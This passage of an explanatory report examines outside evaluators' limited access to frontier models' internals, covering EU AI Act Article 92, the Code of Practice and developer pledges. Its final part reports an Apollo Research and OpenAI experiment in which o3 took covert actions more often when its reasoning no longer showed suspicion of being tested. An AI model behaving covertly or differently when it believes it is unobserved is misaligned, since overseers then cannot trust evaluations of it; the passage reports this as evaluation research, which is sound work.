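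Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude because they don't have access to its hidden states or gradients. Gurnee and colleagues released their code, and an interactive version runs on open models, so others can test the method but not the findings about Claude. The closest thing to an outside check was *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by Dehaene and Naccache (2026). They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the study's researchers before publication, and Anthropic's report changed partly in response.

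### What the rules and pledges cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to the internals of leading models as highly limited and at the developers' discretion. Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission legal power to evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code. It has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2026. Article 92 is broad enough to cover internals, but it does not name activations or attention matrices.

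The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific about access for a company's own evaluators than for outside ones. According to Apollo Research, adequate access for in-house teams includes reasoning text, activations, gradients and logits, as appropriate. The list doesn't name attention weights, though a company could count them as activations. For outside evaluators, the code calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. They suggest that black-box access is today's best practice and that full white-box access would count as more innovative.

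Time also limits what outside evaluators can do. The code sets a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. That might be long enough to run existing analysis code, but hardly long enough to train autoencoders for every layer.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators can work inside a company without being able to read a model's internals, so the pledge alone doesn't guarantee that access. The framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed to governments in June would require developers to engage external evaluators, but that requirement alone doesn't guarantee access to internals either.

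Apollo Research wants firmer terms, under which outside evaluators would get tools equivalent to those a company's own evaluators use, unless the company can show that they aren't needed. These would include access to activations and the means to suppress a model's awareness of being tested.

In a joint experiment, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 model, which users of the public API can't do. Removing passages in which o3 suspected it was being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment did not change o3's activations. As examples of experiments on activations, Apollo Research cites tests that Anthropic ran on its own models.
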